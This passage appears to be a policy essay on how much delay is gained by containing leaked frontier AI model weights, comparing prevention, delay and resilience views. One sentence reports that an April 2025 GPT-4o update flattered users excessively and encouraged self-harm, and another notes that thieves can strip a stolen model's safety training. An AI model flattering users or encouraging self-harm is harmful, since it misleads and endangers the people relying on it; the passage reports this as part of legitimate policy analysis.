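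Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on some of the public questions, deliberately or not. If the private tests are more accurate, containing a leak is worth more than the table suggests.

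The benefit of a delay depends on how people use it. If the leaked model could find 10,000 serious flaws in common software, and defenders using the developer's own copy could fix 50 a day, they would fix 3,150 in 63 days and 8,400 in 168 days. The rest would still be unfixed when an equally good open-weight model came out.

Anthropic tried something like this in April 2026, when it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of putting it on general sale. Through Project Glasswing, trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Their head start lasted only until August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks by itself.

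Finding a flaw protects users only once they receive the fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers before then. Ament and colleagues based their Firefox attacks on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. A month of delay is therefore worth more to a company that updates its customers' software within days than to one that takes three months.

### Why an unreleased model could differ

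All of these lags start from the day a closed model became publicly available. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company finishes a model 120 days before any public model equals it, and open-weight models take another 93 days to catch up, a leak on the day the model was finished would come 213 days before an open equivalent. With the cybersecurity lag in place of the 93 days, the gap would be 318 days.

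It could be longer still, because other developers can't distil a model they have no access to, and they may not even know what it can do. People who want its abilities also can't buy them legally, so demand for the stolen copy would be higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that stolen closed weights could carry the risks of open weights without any of the mitigations, because thieves don't have a developer's reputation or legal position to protect.

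However, the leak itself could shorten the wait. If a company that publishes open-weight models obtained the weights, it could distil them and release the result under its own name.

Governments may also lengthen the lag. If Washington and Beijing restrict powerful open-weight models, as Uren expected, legal equivalents of a leaked model will arrive later or not at all, so containing the leak will become more valuable.

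### Three views on where to spend the effort

*Leaks are irreversible, so prevention matters most.* Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can reliably stop people from running and sharing the copies they already have. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also says that open-weight models have "no undo button" and calls for safety assurances before release.

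Both papers are about deliberate releases, but the reasoning also covers leaks. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, applies it to theft, arguing that thieves can remove the model's safety training and that the developer loses control over who uses it. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people who want American AI companies to have the option of SL5, RAND's highest security level, within three years. Good security would still matter if Chinese companies caught up, because an intruder could also sabotage a model or its training data.

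These arguments are right about copies that have already leaked, and they make a strong case for spending heavily before a leak. But they don't show that responding afterwards is useless. Casper and colleagues themselves say that withdrawing a service can make a model much less accessible.

Toner thinks friction and delay are worth some sacrifice, in reply to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. At first inspectors could watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Toner argues that AI is similar, so a permanent ban would become more intrusive and less effective over time.

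Toner prefers to treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time to prepare. Governments and companies can lengthen it by slowing the spread of a model, or by recognising earlier what future models will be able to do. They could use that time to help power companies and other essential services improve their security, or to stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic.

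But the buffer may be too short. Toner wrote of a lag of "months or years", but nearly all the recent estimates are under ten months. That is enough time to fix a lot of software but not to develop a universal flu vaccine, another of Toner's examples. Toner accepts that AI could advance too quickly for this strategy to prevent a catastrophe, but still thinks using the buffer well is a better bet than a permanent ban.

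*Effort should go into defences that assume wide access.* Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more companies develop it, and that such control also blocks good uses. They want more work on reducing the harm a given ability does once it has spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls for making society more resilient, because prevention alone isn't reliable once weights are public. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets this as an admission that governments can no longer reserve AI's offensive abilities for well-meaning users.

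The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the fullest defence of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They point out that automated tools have long been far better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but software makers used them too, which made them an important part of defence. Against biological attacks, they suggest better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

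Kapoor and Narayanan also say the main weakness of their proposal is that resilience requires money and cooperation from many agencies, companies and local services, which they think the US government has been bad at organising. Restricting a few AI companies is much easier, but they warn that if restrictions are the main defence, one discovery that makes training cheaper could make them all ineffective at once.

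The last two views overlap. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and Toner wants that time spent on resilience. They disagree mostly about how much restriction is justified to gain a few months. Asking a hosting site to delete stolen files takes little effort, so it could be worthwhile even for a 34-day delay. Licensing every open-weight model would heavily burden people who have done nothing wrong, which would be hard to justify for so short a delay.

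The delay could be several times longer with an unreleased model, but defenders can't prepare for abilities they haven't heard about. Anthropic could organise Project Glasswing because it knew what Mythos Preview could do and chose when to tell others. If a secret model leaked, its developer would have to tell software makers and governments within days what the model could do, or the thief would be the only outsider to benefit from the secrecy.
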